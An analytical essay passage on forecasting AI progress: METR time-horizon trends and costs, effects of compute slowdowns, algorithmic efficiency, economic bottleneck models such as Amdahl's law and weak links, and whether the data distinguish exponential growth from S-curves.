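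Ord divided each budget in a METR chart by the time horizon a model achieved with it, which gives a cost per hour of human-equivalent work. At their cheapest, models ranged from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3, compared with $120 for a human engineer. Rates were much higher near the limit of a model's ability. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half, where it fails half the time. Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly rates, which Ord considers moderate evidence that the hourly cost is rising exponentially. He warns that the figures for o3 and GPT-5 may be several times too high, because METR estimated them from an older model's prices.

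The method probably overstates costs for another reason. When the budget goes up, a model's 50% horizon rises largely because the model succeeds at some tasks much longer than that horizon. The budget has to cover those long tasks, but Ord divides it by the shorter horizon. Individual runs in METR's data cost far less. Successful attempts at tasks near a model's 50% horizon cost about 3% of what a person would charge, and this share hasn't risen from one generation of models to the next. Successes tend to be the cheaper attempts, which makes the 3% figure too low, but even with a budget of 1/32 of the human cost per task, the doubling time is still about three months. So far, running costs look like a much weaker limit than training costs.

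### A slowdown with unchanged returns

The effect of slower compute growth on the trend is easy to calculate. Suppose the time horizon doubles whenever compute grows by a fixed multiple *m*, and compute grows by a factor of *g* each year. Then

doubling time in years = log *m* / log *g*

If compute grows fourfold a year and the doubling time is seven months, *m* is 4^(7/12), so each doubling takes about 2.2 times as much compute as the last. If compute growth slows to twofold a year, log *g* halves, because 4 is 2 squared. Each doubling still takes about 2.2 times the compute, but developers need 14 months to get it instead of seven.

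*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* applies a model of this kind to OpenAI's own projection of its compute and finds that one-month horizons at 80% reliability arrive seven years later than the simple trend implies. The result depends on assuming that spending on compute also drives algorithmic progress, so both slow together. The model also excludes AI research that speeds itself up without more compute. Kwa and colleagues expected a milder effect because developers would put more effort into algorithms as compute ran short.

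Recent progress suggests that AI capabilities do not grow in strict proportion to compute. *METR Time Horizons* points out that the doubling time for time horizons roughly halved from 2024, although spending on compute grew no faster than before. After two years at the faster pace, horizons were about ten times longer than they would have been at the old pace. Developers got more from similar growth in compute, at least for a while.

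The effect of a slowdown also depends on when it comes. The table below starts from a 50% horizon of 40 hours in November 2026 and shows when the horizon would reach 167 hours, a working month. The 80% horizon is assumed to be a fifth of the 50% one, and the 99% horizon comes from the same curve.

| Success rate | Doublings still needed | Date at 7 months each | Date if doublings take 14 months from 2030 |
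|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.1 | January 2028 | January 2028 |
| 80% | 4.4 | mid-2029 | mid-2029 |
| 99% | 9.8 | mid-2032 | early 2035 |

If the limits start to slow progress around 2030, AI will still be able to complete month-long software tasks most of the time, but highly reliable work will be delayed by years. *METR Time Horizons* reports that some people at AI companies have thought about artificial general intelligence in a similar way. Either it arrives during the current build-up of compute, or the build-up ends first and many years of slower improvement follow. On this view, the build-up would end because continuing it past 2030 would cost trillions of dollars.

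### Whether algorithms would keep improving

Better algorithms are the obvious way to offset diminishing returns. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year hardware performance per dollar grows 1.5-fold, spending on hardware grows 2.5-fold and algorithms become three times as efficient. Together, these make effective compute grow about elevenfold a year. If spending levelled off and the other two trends continued, it would still grow 4.5-fold a year, and a seven-month doubling time would lengthen only to about 11 months. But if algorithmic progress slowed in proportion to the growth of compute, the doubling time would be about 23 months. A large part of the dispute over diminishing returns therefore depends on whether algorithms improve independently of compute.

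The standard estimates treat algorithmic progress and scale as independent. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. It also considered whether new algorithms change the exponent of the scaling law, which would make them more valuable at larger scales, but judged the effect negligible.

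To test this, Gundlach and colleagues removed well-known improvements one at a time from a small modern language model and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements saved less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate savings gave 21.7, but the improvements partly overlapped, and together they saved only a factor of 7.9. Even after adding published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested, the researchers could account for less than a hundredfold gain at small scale, far below 22,000.

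Most of the difference seems to come from changes whose benefit grows with compute. The largest was the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network, to transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM to reach a modest level of loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to 2023 compute budgets gives a 352-fold saving. Chinchilla's better balance between model size and data adds a factor of 3.7. Smaller improvements bring the total saving to 3,360-fold, and changes whose benefit depends on compute account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

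On this account, much of the progress credited to a steady stream of better ideas came from a few ideas whose benefits grew with compute. A limit on compute would then slow algorithmic progress too. It would also make new ideas harder to find, because an improvement that matters at large scale can look unimpressive in a small experiment.

The evidence for this is only suggestive. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and the 352-fold figure comes from extending the fitted lines far beyond that size. The study also stops in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning and reasoning, which have driven much of the progress since.

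*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past progress favoured large scales, and illustrates the possible effect with two simple models. Let *A* be the quality of algorithms and *T* the amount of training compute. The first model makes the usual assumption that capability equals *A* × *T*, so doubling *A* doubles capability. The second is an extreme alternative in which capability equals min(*A*, *T*) × *T*. If *A* and *T* are both 10, capability is 100. Doubling *A* alone changes nothing, while doubling both gives 400. From that point, even a large improvement in algorithms, including one made by AI researchers, would not raise capability without more compute.

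But the same paper suggests that developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to scale up. If so, developers with fixed budgets would look for other kinds of improvement, and might well find them. Nobody has tested this, because the field hasn't yet had a long period in which compute stopped growing.

### Falling gains on a test with a maximum score

Some versions of the argument are much weaker. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, compares spending on AI research and development with yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The gains fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while annual spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. El Louadi concludes that returns are diminishing and counts this as evidence against a coming intelligence explosion.

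No model can score more than 100% on MMLU, so gains have to shrink as models approach the top. Suppose a model's ability rises by the same amount every year and its score follows the usual S-shaped curve. Starting from 50%, it might score 73%, 88%, 95% and 98% in the following years. The yearly gains would shrink from 23 points to 15, 7 and 3, even though its ability was rising as fast as before. El Louadi's figures show that MMLU has become too easy, but they can't show whether AI is improving more slowly. Stanford HAI makes the general point that AI is advancing faster than the tests meant to measure it.

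The Epoch Capabilities Index, which doesn't depend on any single test, shows progress speeding up over part of the same period. After the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

The index still supports a good argument for diminishing returns. It has gone up by a fixed number of points while developers multiplied their compute, so each further point has taken more compute than the last.

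### Lower error and more useful work

The main reply is that a model's error doesn't directly measure its usefulness. A scaling law predicts how well a model guesses the next token, and a small improvement in that can make the model much more useful for tasks that need many correct steps in a row.

Fogelson and colleagues set out a simple version of this. Suppose a task has *n* steps, the model gets each one wrong with probability *ε*, and a single mistake ruins the whole task. The chance of success is (1 − *ε*)^*n*. For a 50% chance,

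*n* = log 0.5 / log(1 − *ε*) ≈ 0.69 / *ε*

A model with an error rate of 1% per step has about a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task without an error. At 0.5%, it has the same chance of completing a 138-step task. Halving the error rate doubles the length of task the model can complete, whether the rate falls from 1% to 0.5% or from 0.1% to 0.05%. If the error rate falls by a constant proportion every year, task length therefore grows exponentially, even though each halving takes many times more compute.

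This explains how returns can diminish on one measure while progress on another stays exponential, but not why the horizon has grown so fast. If halving the error takes 90 times the effective compute, and effective compute grows tenfold a year, the horizon should double only about every two years, but it has doubled every four to seven months. The calculation assumes that errors in predicting text are equivalent to errors in carrying out a task, and that models never notice and fix their mistakes. Reinforcement learning, which trains models on completing the task itself, probably explains some of the gap. The faster pace therefore depends on something beyond the scaling law, so the law is no assurance that the pace will last.

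The measure that matters depends on the work. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers. One checks the AI's code every few hours and wants fewer mistakes in each batch, so this engineer has less left to gain as accuracy nears 100%. The other wants to hand over increasingly long projects and keeps benefiting from every further reduction in error. Chess programs illustrate the first case. They may keep getting stronger for a long time, but a cheap smartphone can already beat the world champion, so the extra strength has no value to anyone who only wants to beat human players.

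Genewein and colleagues conclude that exponential growth in effective compute could lead to linear growth in capability, exponential growth, or anything in between. Progress will be steady but slow if each new capability takes ten times the effective compute of the last, and exponential if capabilities grow in proportion to effective compute. We can't tell which is right from scaling laws alone, because they don't show what a given reduction in error lets a model do. This is a good reply to anyone who infers slow progress from the exponent alone, but not to the claim about supply, since exponential growth in capability also slows if effective compute stops growing exponentially.

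A shortage of compute would hold back the most capable models first, while the cost of using existing abilities would continue to fall. Genewein and colleagues estimate that even without further growth in spending, better hardware and algorithms would cut the compute cost of a fixed AI workload at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $15,000 in eight years. Almost anyone could then afford to give AI work that only the richest companies can pay for now. A great deal of work could therefore be automated without more capable models, though not tasks that no model can do at any price.

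## The argument from tasks that resist automation

According to the argument from bottleneck tasks, AI's capability may keep rising, but full automation does not follow, because the tasks AI can't do hold back the rest. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, considers this the main reason economists expect much less growth from AI than AI researchers do.

### The speed-up formula

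Suppose AI does a fraction *f* of some piece of work *s* times faster than people, and the rest takes as long as before. Work that used to take one day now takes (1 − *f*) + *f*/*s* days, so

total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs on extra processors. As *s* grows, *f*/*s* shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − *f*). If AI does 90% of the work, the speed-up can't exceed tenfold, even if AI takes no time.

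| Share of the work AI does | AI 10× faster | AI 100× faster | AI instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 90% | 5.3× | 9.2× | 10× |
| 99% | 9.2× | 50× | 100× |
| 99.9% | 9.9× | 91× | 1,000× |

Making AI 100 times faster than people instead of 10 times adds little to the overall gain when AI does half the work, but multiplies that gain more than fivefold when AI does 99% of it.

The cap is low in software, where AI is most advanced. AI as Normal Technology's *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* cites a 2019 review in which developers spent 9% to 61% of their time coding, depending on the study. If coding became instant and nothing else changed, they would work 1.1 to 2.6 times as fast.

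The formula assumes a fixed list of tasks, needed in fixed proportions. That is reasonable for a single project but not for a whole economy, where people buy more of whatever becomes cheaper.

### Weak links in the economy

Two Stanford economists, Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use a more flexible formula. Total output *Y* depends on the output *Y*ᵢ of each task:

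*Y* = (Σ *Y*ᵢ^((η−1)/η))^(η/(η−1))

The elasticity of substitution, η, measures how easily more output from one task can make up for a shortage of another's. Jones and Tonetti assume that η is below 1, which makes tasks complements, meaning that each is essential and none can fully replace another. The inner exponent is then negative, so a task with infinite output adds zero to the sum, and the total can never exceed the output of the scarcest task. They call tasks that limit output in this way weak links. The idea goes back to a 1993 economic model named after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*.

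Now suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share *c* of GDP, and nothing else changes. GDP rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − *c*))^(η/(1−η))

At η = 0.5 the exponent is 1, and the result is the cap from the speed-up formula, with cost shares in place of time shares. Jones and Tonetti apply the formula with η = 0.3 to two cases. In the first, software, which is about 2% of GDP, becomes infinite. In the second, cognitive labour, which they take to be half of all labour and so a third of GDP, becomes infinite.

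| Elasticity η | GDP gain from infinite software | GDP gain from infinite cognitive labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 | unlimited | unlimited |

The result depends heavily on η. Most of the estimates Jones and Tonetti cite for how easily capital substitutes for labour lie between 0.3 and 0.7, and they treat these estimates as an upper limit on η. They also note that a chip has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but the share of income that goes to computers fell from 4.3% around 2000 to about 3%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share should have grown as it became cheap.

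The 19% figure excludes any work the displaced workers do next, because the calculation holds the output of every other task fixed. In this example, the displaced workers are half of the workforce, measured by pay. If they all moved into the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, labour in those jobs would double, and the same formula would give a gain of 48%.

To study growth over time, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop in which new ideas improve machines, machines take over more tasks, output rises, and part of that output pays for research into more ideas. They run two versions of this model.

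In the first version, AI continues the pattern of past automation, in which machines' productivity grew 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. Growth rises slowly from 2% a year to 2.5% in 2075, and by 2060 incomes are only 13% higher than they would be on the old trend. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry, where the gap was 9.5 points. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In May, the slides *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) raised the second version's growth figure for 2040 to 13% and concluded that growth could explode, but slowly.

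Jones and Tonetti also compare futures in which machines eventually do every task with one in which 3% of tasks always need people. In the latter case, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which they assume people improve. But in the version that continues past patterns, the paths look the same for 75 years. So decades of ordinary growth figures would not show whether any tasks permanently resist automation.

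The weakest input is the history of automation. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each industry and judge when machines took them over. Its answers put the automated share at 33% in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If automation happened at half the pace ChatGPT reported, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improved than people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The growth paths are best read as illustrations of how weak links work rather than as forecasts.

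Long-run growth data provide simpler evidence for the cautious version. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), an account of a later article by Jones, notes that US income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, through electrification, antibiotics and the internet. A desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet growth didn't speed up. But none of those technologies could do most of the tasks in an office, so the precedent applies to AI only if AI also leaves important work undone. People who expect that disagree about which work it will be.

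### Moravec's paradox and remote work

Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, is the observation that tasks that are easy for people tend to be hard for machines, and the reverse. For example, a machine can beat people at chess long before it can tidy a room. The usual explanation is that human sight, balance and dexterity evolved over millions of years, while skills such as long division were never selected for.

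In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) applies the paradox to desk work. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and about 1,000 times faster at translation, but less than ten times faster at tasks like researching a question online and writing it up. Erdil infers that AI's advantage shrinks as tasks get closer to what human brains do well. He therefore expects that automating all remote work will at first require at least as much computing power as the brains of the people now doing it.

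If one brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, the figure Erdil uses, all human brains together perform about 10²⁵. Nvidia's data-centre chips together supplied 4 × 10²¹ at the end of 2024, or 1/2,500 as much. Erdil calculates that in 20 years, spending $10 trillion a year on computing could buy 10²⁶. But the chips would match humanity's 10²⁵ sooner, in about eight and a half years (around mid-2033), if their total grew 2.5-fold a year, the recent growth rate of AI chip sales.

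Erdil's median of about 20 years relies more on revenue. He estimated that the world pays about $20 trillion a year for work people can do remotely, and took this as the revenue AI would earn by automating it. At the past growth rate of Nvidia's revenue, AI would have reached that level seven or eight years after he wrote in April 2025. He thought such growth was unlikely to last. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, then grew ten times more slowly after the dotcom boom. Erdil expected AI's growth rate to fall by about 30% with each doubling, and put the probability of full automation of remote work within ten years at about 30%.

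The slowdown hasn't come so far. Xinhua reported in November 2026 that Nvidia's quarterly revenue had doubled in a year to $115.8 billion. At one doubling a year, revenue would reach an annual rate of $20 trillion in spring 2032, at the early end of the extrapolation that Erdil considered too optimistic. This is only modest evidence against him, since the internet boom also lasted ten doublings, and chip sales reflect what buyers hope to do with AI as well as what it already does.

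His claim about costs has also held up poorly in software. He expected AI to become slower and more expensive as it took on longer and more independent work. In METR's data, the cost of successful attempts hasn't risen relative to human pay as tasks have got longer. However, software may be unusually favourable to AI, and the paradox implies that the problems would appear in other kinds of work.

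Erdil argues that there will be a long delay before AI can do all remote work, and his argument also depends on his doubt that automated AI research could shorten that delay much. He doesn't think any remote work is permanently out of reach, and he expects explosive growth once AI has automated most of the economy.

### Work that nobody has specified

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor describe AI as a "normal technology". They think it may matter as much as the industrial revolution did but will change the economy through the same slow process as earlier inventions. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan's July keynote, divides this process into four stages: better models, products built on them, early adoption, and adaptation, in which organisations, laws and working habits change. The last stage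 takes decades. For example, factory owners first replaced their steam engines with electric generators and gained little. It took them 40 years to learn that electricity could deliver power anywhere in a building, and to rearrange the factory around the assembly line.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe software development, and much other office work, as a sandwich with three layers. People decide what to build, execute the plan, and deliver a result they are accountable for. AI shortens the middle layer, execution, which Narayanan estimates is perhaps a third of the work. Even instant, perfect execution would then make a team only 1.5 times as fast.

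They argue that better models won't remove the outer layers. Once everyone can leave a decision to AI, making it well gives nobody an advantage, so people compete over harder decisions. A society can also choose to keep people accountable by legally requiring that a person answer for the product. They compare the future engineer to a crane operator, who controls the machine that does the lifting.

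In September 2026 Narayanan took this further in a Substack note, posted as aisnakeoil. He predicted that even 100% task automation in most cognitive jobs would bring no sudden change. He argued that people can hand AI any work they understand well enough to specify as a task, but they keep the "interstitial tasks", the work between the specified tasks, which is essential but hard to formalise.

This is partly true by definition. If AI takes over everything that people can specify, the remaining work is whatever nobody has specified, which "100% task automation" never included. The definition doesn't settle whether AI can do that work too, because that depends on what AI is capable of. An agent that finishes a week-long project already makes many choices that nobody spelled out for it.

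The argument about competition has a similar gap. People will keep making the harder decisions only as long as their involvement improves those decisions. If AI alone decides as well as AI and a person together, a firm gains nothing by paying the person. Accountability is a stronger barrier because it doesn't depend on ability, but it lasts only where governments and customers insist on it. Narayanan presents human control as worth fighting for, not as certain.

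He also says the theory holds unless some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, makes AI's future effects very different from past ones. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, notes that Narayanan and Kapoor don't mean their division of labour to apply to "superintelligent" AI, a concept they consider incoherent as usually defined. Someone who expects AI to surpass people at judgement as well as execution therefore disagrees with a premise of their argument about jobs.

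Narayanan replies that many obstacles lie outside the laboratory. A new medicine needs clinical trials, which can involve thousands of patients and take 10 to 15 years. The need for trials would slow medical progress however capable AI becomes, but it doesn't show that people must run them.

### The hardest problems set the pace

Ramani, a journalist at *The Economist*, and Wang, a research engineer at Google DeepMind, made a broader version of the argument in 2023. They imagine an economy that produces only opinion pieces and buildings. If AI makes writing 100 times faster but does not speed up construction, the economy might only double, because opinion pieces cannot substitute for buildings. The speed-up formula gives the same result if writing is half of the work.

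The economist William Baumol described this pattern in the 1960s. As factories and farms became more productive, televisions and food got cheaper while wages rose. Teaching and nursing still required about as many hours as before, so they became relatively expensive and took up a growing share of income. The sectors that improve least therefore come to make up most of the economy, and overall growth slows towards theirs.

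Ramani and Wang apply the same reasoning to invention. If research consists of summarising papers and moving fluids between test tubes, a machine that summarises instantly still leaves researchers waiting for the test tubes. They list obstacles of several kinds:

- Robots lag far behind language models at fine movement, such as tying shoelaces.
- Much expertise is tacit. An experienced cook can't write down everything that makes a recipe work, so no model can learn it from text.
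- Rules and interests keep people in jobs that machines could already do. London still employs Underground drivers, although the technology to replace at least part of their work is decades old.
- Some work has value because a person does it, including parts of teaching, care and art.

They argue that these obstacles are stronger together, since clearing most of them leaves the rest in charge of the pace.

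Some of their evidence is now outdated. They quoted a 2023 assessment that the industry had "comprehensively failed" to produce AI drivers, but *Fortune* reported that by November 2026 Waymo's driverless cars were giving more than half a million rides a week. They also cited a warning that a further tenfold increase in computing was impractical, but training runs have since grown by much more than that. When a similar criticism came up in a discussion of the essay, they replied that the exact limit didn't matter and that what counts is removing the last bottleneck.

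That reply is logically sound, but it makes the argument hard to test, because no amount of progress counts against it until the last obstacle is overcome. It also works best if the obstacles are independent. Ramani and Wang acknowledge that theirs may overlap, and one advance in how AI learns from practice could help with both robots and tacit knowledge. No improvement in AI removes the preference for human work, so that preference is the best candidate for a permanent limit on automating the whole economy, though it matters much less for coding or AI research.

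### Bottlenecks as targets

One reply is that a bottleneck attracts effort, because whoever automates a task that holds up everything else can earn a great deal. Jones also notes that weak links earn high returns.

Coey objects that in Jones and Tonetti's model, a single stock of ideas improves machines at all tasks, whereas real companies would direct their research at the tasks holding them back. The model also doesn't let AI ideas improve AI in particular, or include digital workers whose numbers grow with investment. Coey adds that calibrating it on 40 years or more of data gives little weight to what AI has done in the past few years. These are reasons to expect faster growth, but Coey concedes that "it takes a model to beat a model" and doesn't calculate how much faster growth would be.

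The effect could be large. In the version that continues past patterns, machines initially take over 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, compared with 4% in the computer industry version. If these rates stayed constant, halving the remaining tasks would take 41 years in the first version and 17 in the second.

High returns to automating a task don't guarantee that anyone will find a way to do it, though. Teaching and health care have been expensive bottlenecks for decades, yet little of the work has been automated. People who expect more from AI have to explain why it will succeed where earlier technology failed.

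Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) answers that earlier machines each did one kind of task, while AI now learns across many. The post predicts robots that do general physical work as well as a typical person by around 2030, and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor attributes nearly all of the difference between this growth forecast and Jones's 13% to the date of those robots. The evidence is the trend in METR's time horizons, extended to physical work, and some demonstrations of dexterity. Extending the trend this way is a big step, as METR itself expects horizons to vary widely between kinds of work. Driverless cars give some support to each side, because they did arrive but needed more than 20 years after the US Defense Department's 2005 race for self-driving vehicles.

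The post also points out that the elasticity η makes human labour a limit on growth only while humans do the weak-link tasks. Once machines do all the work, the remaining limits are things like energy and land, so a fully automated economy could still grow slowly. GDP growth is therefore a poor test of full automation, and the low growth figures in weak-link models are not in themselves evidence that people will keep their tasks.

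### Reorganising the work

Firms can also change the list of tasks, which the speed-up formula treats as fixed. The factory owners who gained from electricity removed the old machines' belts and shafts instead of running them faster. AI might allow a similar change in software. Narayanan speculates that companies will stop buying programs made for everyone and build their own for each team. A team that builds its own tools would presumably spend less time finding out what distant customers want, part of the "decide" layer that supposedly resists automation.

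The normal-technology view already accounts for reorganisation, and the dispute is over how fast it happens. Electrification took 40 years partly because owners had to rebuild factories. Changing how an office uses software takes much less construction but can still require new contracts, training and rules about who is responsible. A new firm that starts with AI avoids some of this, so competition might speed up the change even if existing firms adapt slowly.

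Reorganisation can also create work for people. Narayanan argues that the human work before and after the part AI speeds up is, if anything, growing, because more output means more to choose between and check. Ramani and Wang quote a lawyer who expects AI to draft clauses for the 1,000 most likely edge cases and the two sides to then argue over them for weeks. When extra output creates tasks like these, the human share of the work can rise even though AI still does everything it did before.

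### How much a cap still allows

A tenfold cap is still very high. At 2% growth a year, income per person takes about 116 years to rise tenfold. Infinite productivity in 95% of tasks would multiply output by 3.6 even with Jones and Tonetti's low elasticity, and by 20 with an elasticity of 0.5. Jones himself expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

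A cap doesn't protect most jobs either. If AI makes each worker ten times as productive, a firm that wants the same output needs a tenth of its staff. It keeps all its staff only if it can sell ten times as much. A field can therefore lose most of its jobs without being fully automated, or be 90% automated and still employ as many workers as before.

The last few per cent matter most for growth. Moving from 90% to 99% of the work raises the cap from 10 to 100, and at 100% the only cap is the speed of AI itself. For this reason, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argue in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) that full automation would be hard to reconcile with anything but explosive growth. The effects of automation could still be spread over many years if the last tasks needed far more computing power and data than the first. On this account, one would expect a long period of modest gains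 whether the last tasks are automated in ten years or never, so slow growth today isn't evidence for one outcome over the other.

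## Whether the data can tell exponential growth from an S-curve

Ge, Bastani and Bastani reported in February 2026 that AI progress was already slowing. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, they fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons and found that growth had passed its inflection point eight months earlier. Later models soon exceeded that curve's ceiling. But other S-curves still fit the data, because an S-curve far below its ceiling looks just like an exponential.

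### Why the two look alike

The usual S-curve is the logistic curve:

*h*(*t*) = *K* / (1 + e^−*r*(*t* − *t*₀))

*K* is the ceiling, *r* the initial growth rate and *t*₀ the inflection point, where *h* is half of *K*. Long before *t*₀, the exponential term is so large that the 1 is negligible, and *h* is close to *K* × e^(*r*(*t* − *t*₀)), an ordinary exponential. The growth rate is *r*(1 − *h*/*K*), so it falls as *h* approaches *K*. The table shows how this slows a trend that starts with a seven-month doubling time.

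| Horizon as a share of the ceiling | Growth rate compared with the start | Doubling time at that moment |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 7.1 months |
| 10% | 90% | 7.8 months |
| 25% | 75% | 9.3 months |
| 50% | 50% | 14 months |
| 90% | 10% | 70 months |

When the horizon has reached a tenth of the ceiling, its doubling time has lengthened by less than a month. Nobody could detect that change when a single model's horizon is uncertain by a factor of two or more, even though the ceiling is only 3.3 doublings away. A long straight trend on a log scale is therefore no evidence against a ceiling a few doublings further up.

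### The inflection point in June 2025

Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to data on the 15 models that METR had labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (released in November 2025). They estimated that the inflection point was June 6, 2025, whereas METR had also tried an S-curve and reported an inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues also called continued exponential growth plausible, and said they aimed to show how fragile the existing forecasts were, not to replace them.

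The fitted curve reaches half its final height at the inflection point, so its ceiling is twice its value there. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's horizons for models released around that time: 1 hour 32 minutes for o3 in April and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4 in July. These put the curve at about 1 hour 43 minutes in early June, and its ceiling at roughly three and a half hours.

Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't in their data, already had a measured horizon of just under five hours. This didn't settle much, because the 95% confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours, according to a comment on shash42's *how to game the metr plot* (2025). The 12-hour result for Opus 4.6 a few weeks later was much stronger evidence against the ceiling, because even the lower bound of its interval, 5.3 hours, was well above it. By November 2026 the newest models were at about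 40 hours, nearly 12 times the ceiling.

The curve went wrong largely because of how Ge and colleagues measured its errors. They chose the S-curve with the smallest squared error in the horizon itself, while METR fits its line to the logarithm of the horizon. Missing GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes by 10% is an error of about 14 minutes, which adds 188 to the sum of squared errors. Putting GPT-2's two-second horizon at zero adds only 0.001. The handful of models from 2025 therefore determine almost the whole shape of the curve.

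An S-curve with a ceiling of three and a half hours that passes near o3 and GPT-5 fits the early models poorly. It must have started with a doubling time of about three months. Traced back to 2019, it gives GPT-2 a horizon of well under a hundredth of a second, more than seven doublings too low.

By Ge and colleagues' own measure, the S-curve still appears to fit much better than METR's exponential, with a typical error of about 5 minutes against 18. They acknowledge that this comparison is unfair, since METR's line minimises a different error, and that they tested every curve on the same models they had used to fit it. Measuring error in logarithms suits these data better because the uncertainty grows with the horizon. An error of 14 minutes would be enormous for GPT-4, whose horizon was about four minutes, but trivial for Opus 4.6.

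### Two S-curves multiplied together

Ge and colleagues also proposed a reason why growth might look exponential and then stop. They split a model's ability into what it can do without step-by-step reasoning and what reasoning adds:

horizon = *γ*₁ × base × (1 + *γ*₂ × reasoning)

Base and reasoning each follow an S-curve over time, and *γ*₁ and *γ*₂ are constants. The reasoning term is zero for models that don't reason. On this account, base ability grew quickly while developers scaled up data and model size, then began to level off as reasoning arrived and kept the total rising. The fitted inflection points are November 21, 2024 for base ability and June 6, 2026 for reasoning.

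This model at first did better than the single S-curve because it stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026. But each S-curve can at most double after its inflection point, so under this model the horizon could grow less than fourfold from July on. METR's older trend, started from GPT-5 and doubling every seven months, gives about seven hours for July. That puts the ceiling below 28 hours, and the newest models passed it by November.

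To support the general idea, Ge and colleagues proved a theorem about *k* S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points:

*f*(*x*) = σ(*x* − *α*) × σ(*x* − 2*α*) × … × σ(*x* − *kα*), with *α* at least 2

Before the first inflection point, every factor grows exponentially, so *f* grows like e^*kx*. Each factor stops contributing to growth once it passes its own inflection point. Between the first and last inflection points, *f* is roughly exp(−(*α*/2)(*k* − *x*/*α*)²), which is a parabola on a log scale and flattens towards the top. After the last inflection point, *f* stays between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling.

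So a series of technologies that each run out can keep a total growing for a long time, and growth ends when no new technology replaces the last one. But the theorem assumes a fixed number of technologies, so it can't show that AI is close to its last. It also predicts that growth slows each time a technology levels off. With four technologies, the doubling time is a third longer after the first levels off, twice as long after the second and four times as long after the third. METR's doubling times have instead become shorter. The fitted model can allow for shorter doubling times because it adds reasoning to 1, which lets a new technology speed up growth when it first appears. The theorem covers only the simpler product.

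Someone could defend the theory by adding a third S-curve for whatever drove progress in 2026. The theory may be right, but if it gets another curve whenever growth continues, it can't predict when growth will end. Ge and colleagues accept that the main question is whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning is coming, and that no one can answer it by fitting curves.

### Four curves through the same points

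An S-curve can also have its ceiling on the log scale, which makes it harder to rule out. Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four paths for AI ability to METR's newer data: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law, and an S-curve with a ceiling on ability. On Moss's scale, ability is linear in the logarithm of the horizon, so the straight line means exponential growth in horizons. The quadratic and the power law both came out faster than exponential. All four paths fitted about equally well. The table gives the average date at which each would reach two 50% horizons. The longer one, 125 years, is a level some forecasters associate with the full automation of coding.

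| Path of ability | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| S-curve | almost never | almost never |

Thomas Kwa of METR replied that the data go back to 2019 and that most of these curves probably wouldn't fit the older models. Moss added those models and still found little difference between the four curves, although the addition created a visible kink in the trend that no single smooth curve fit well. The power law allowed for slower-than-exponential growth, but the data didn't support it. Moss's S-curve has also remained consistent with new results for longer than those of Ge and colleagues, because the newest models are still two doublings short of a month. If models reach a month, this curve will be in doubt too.

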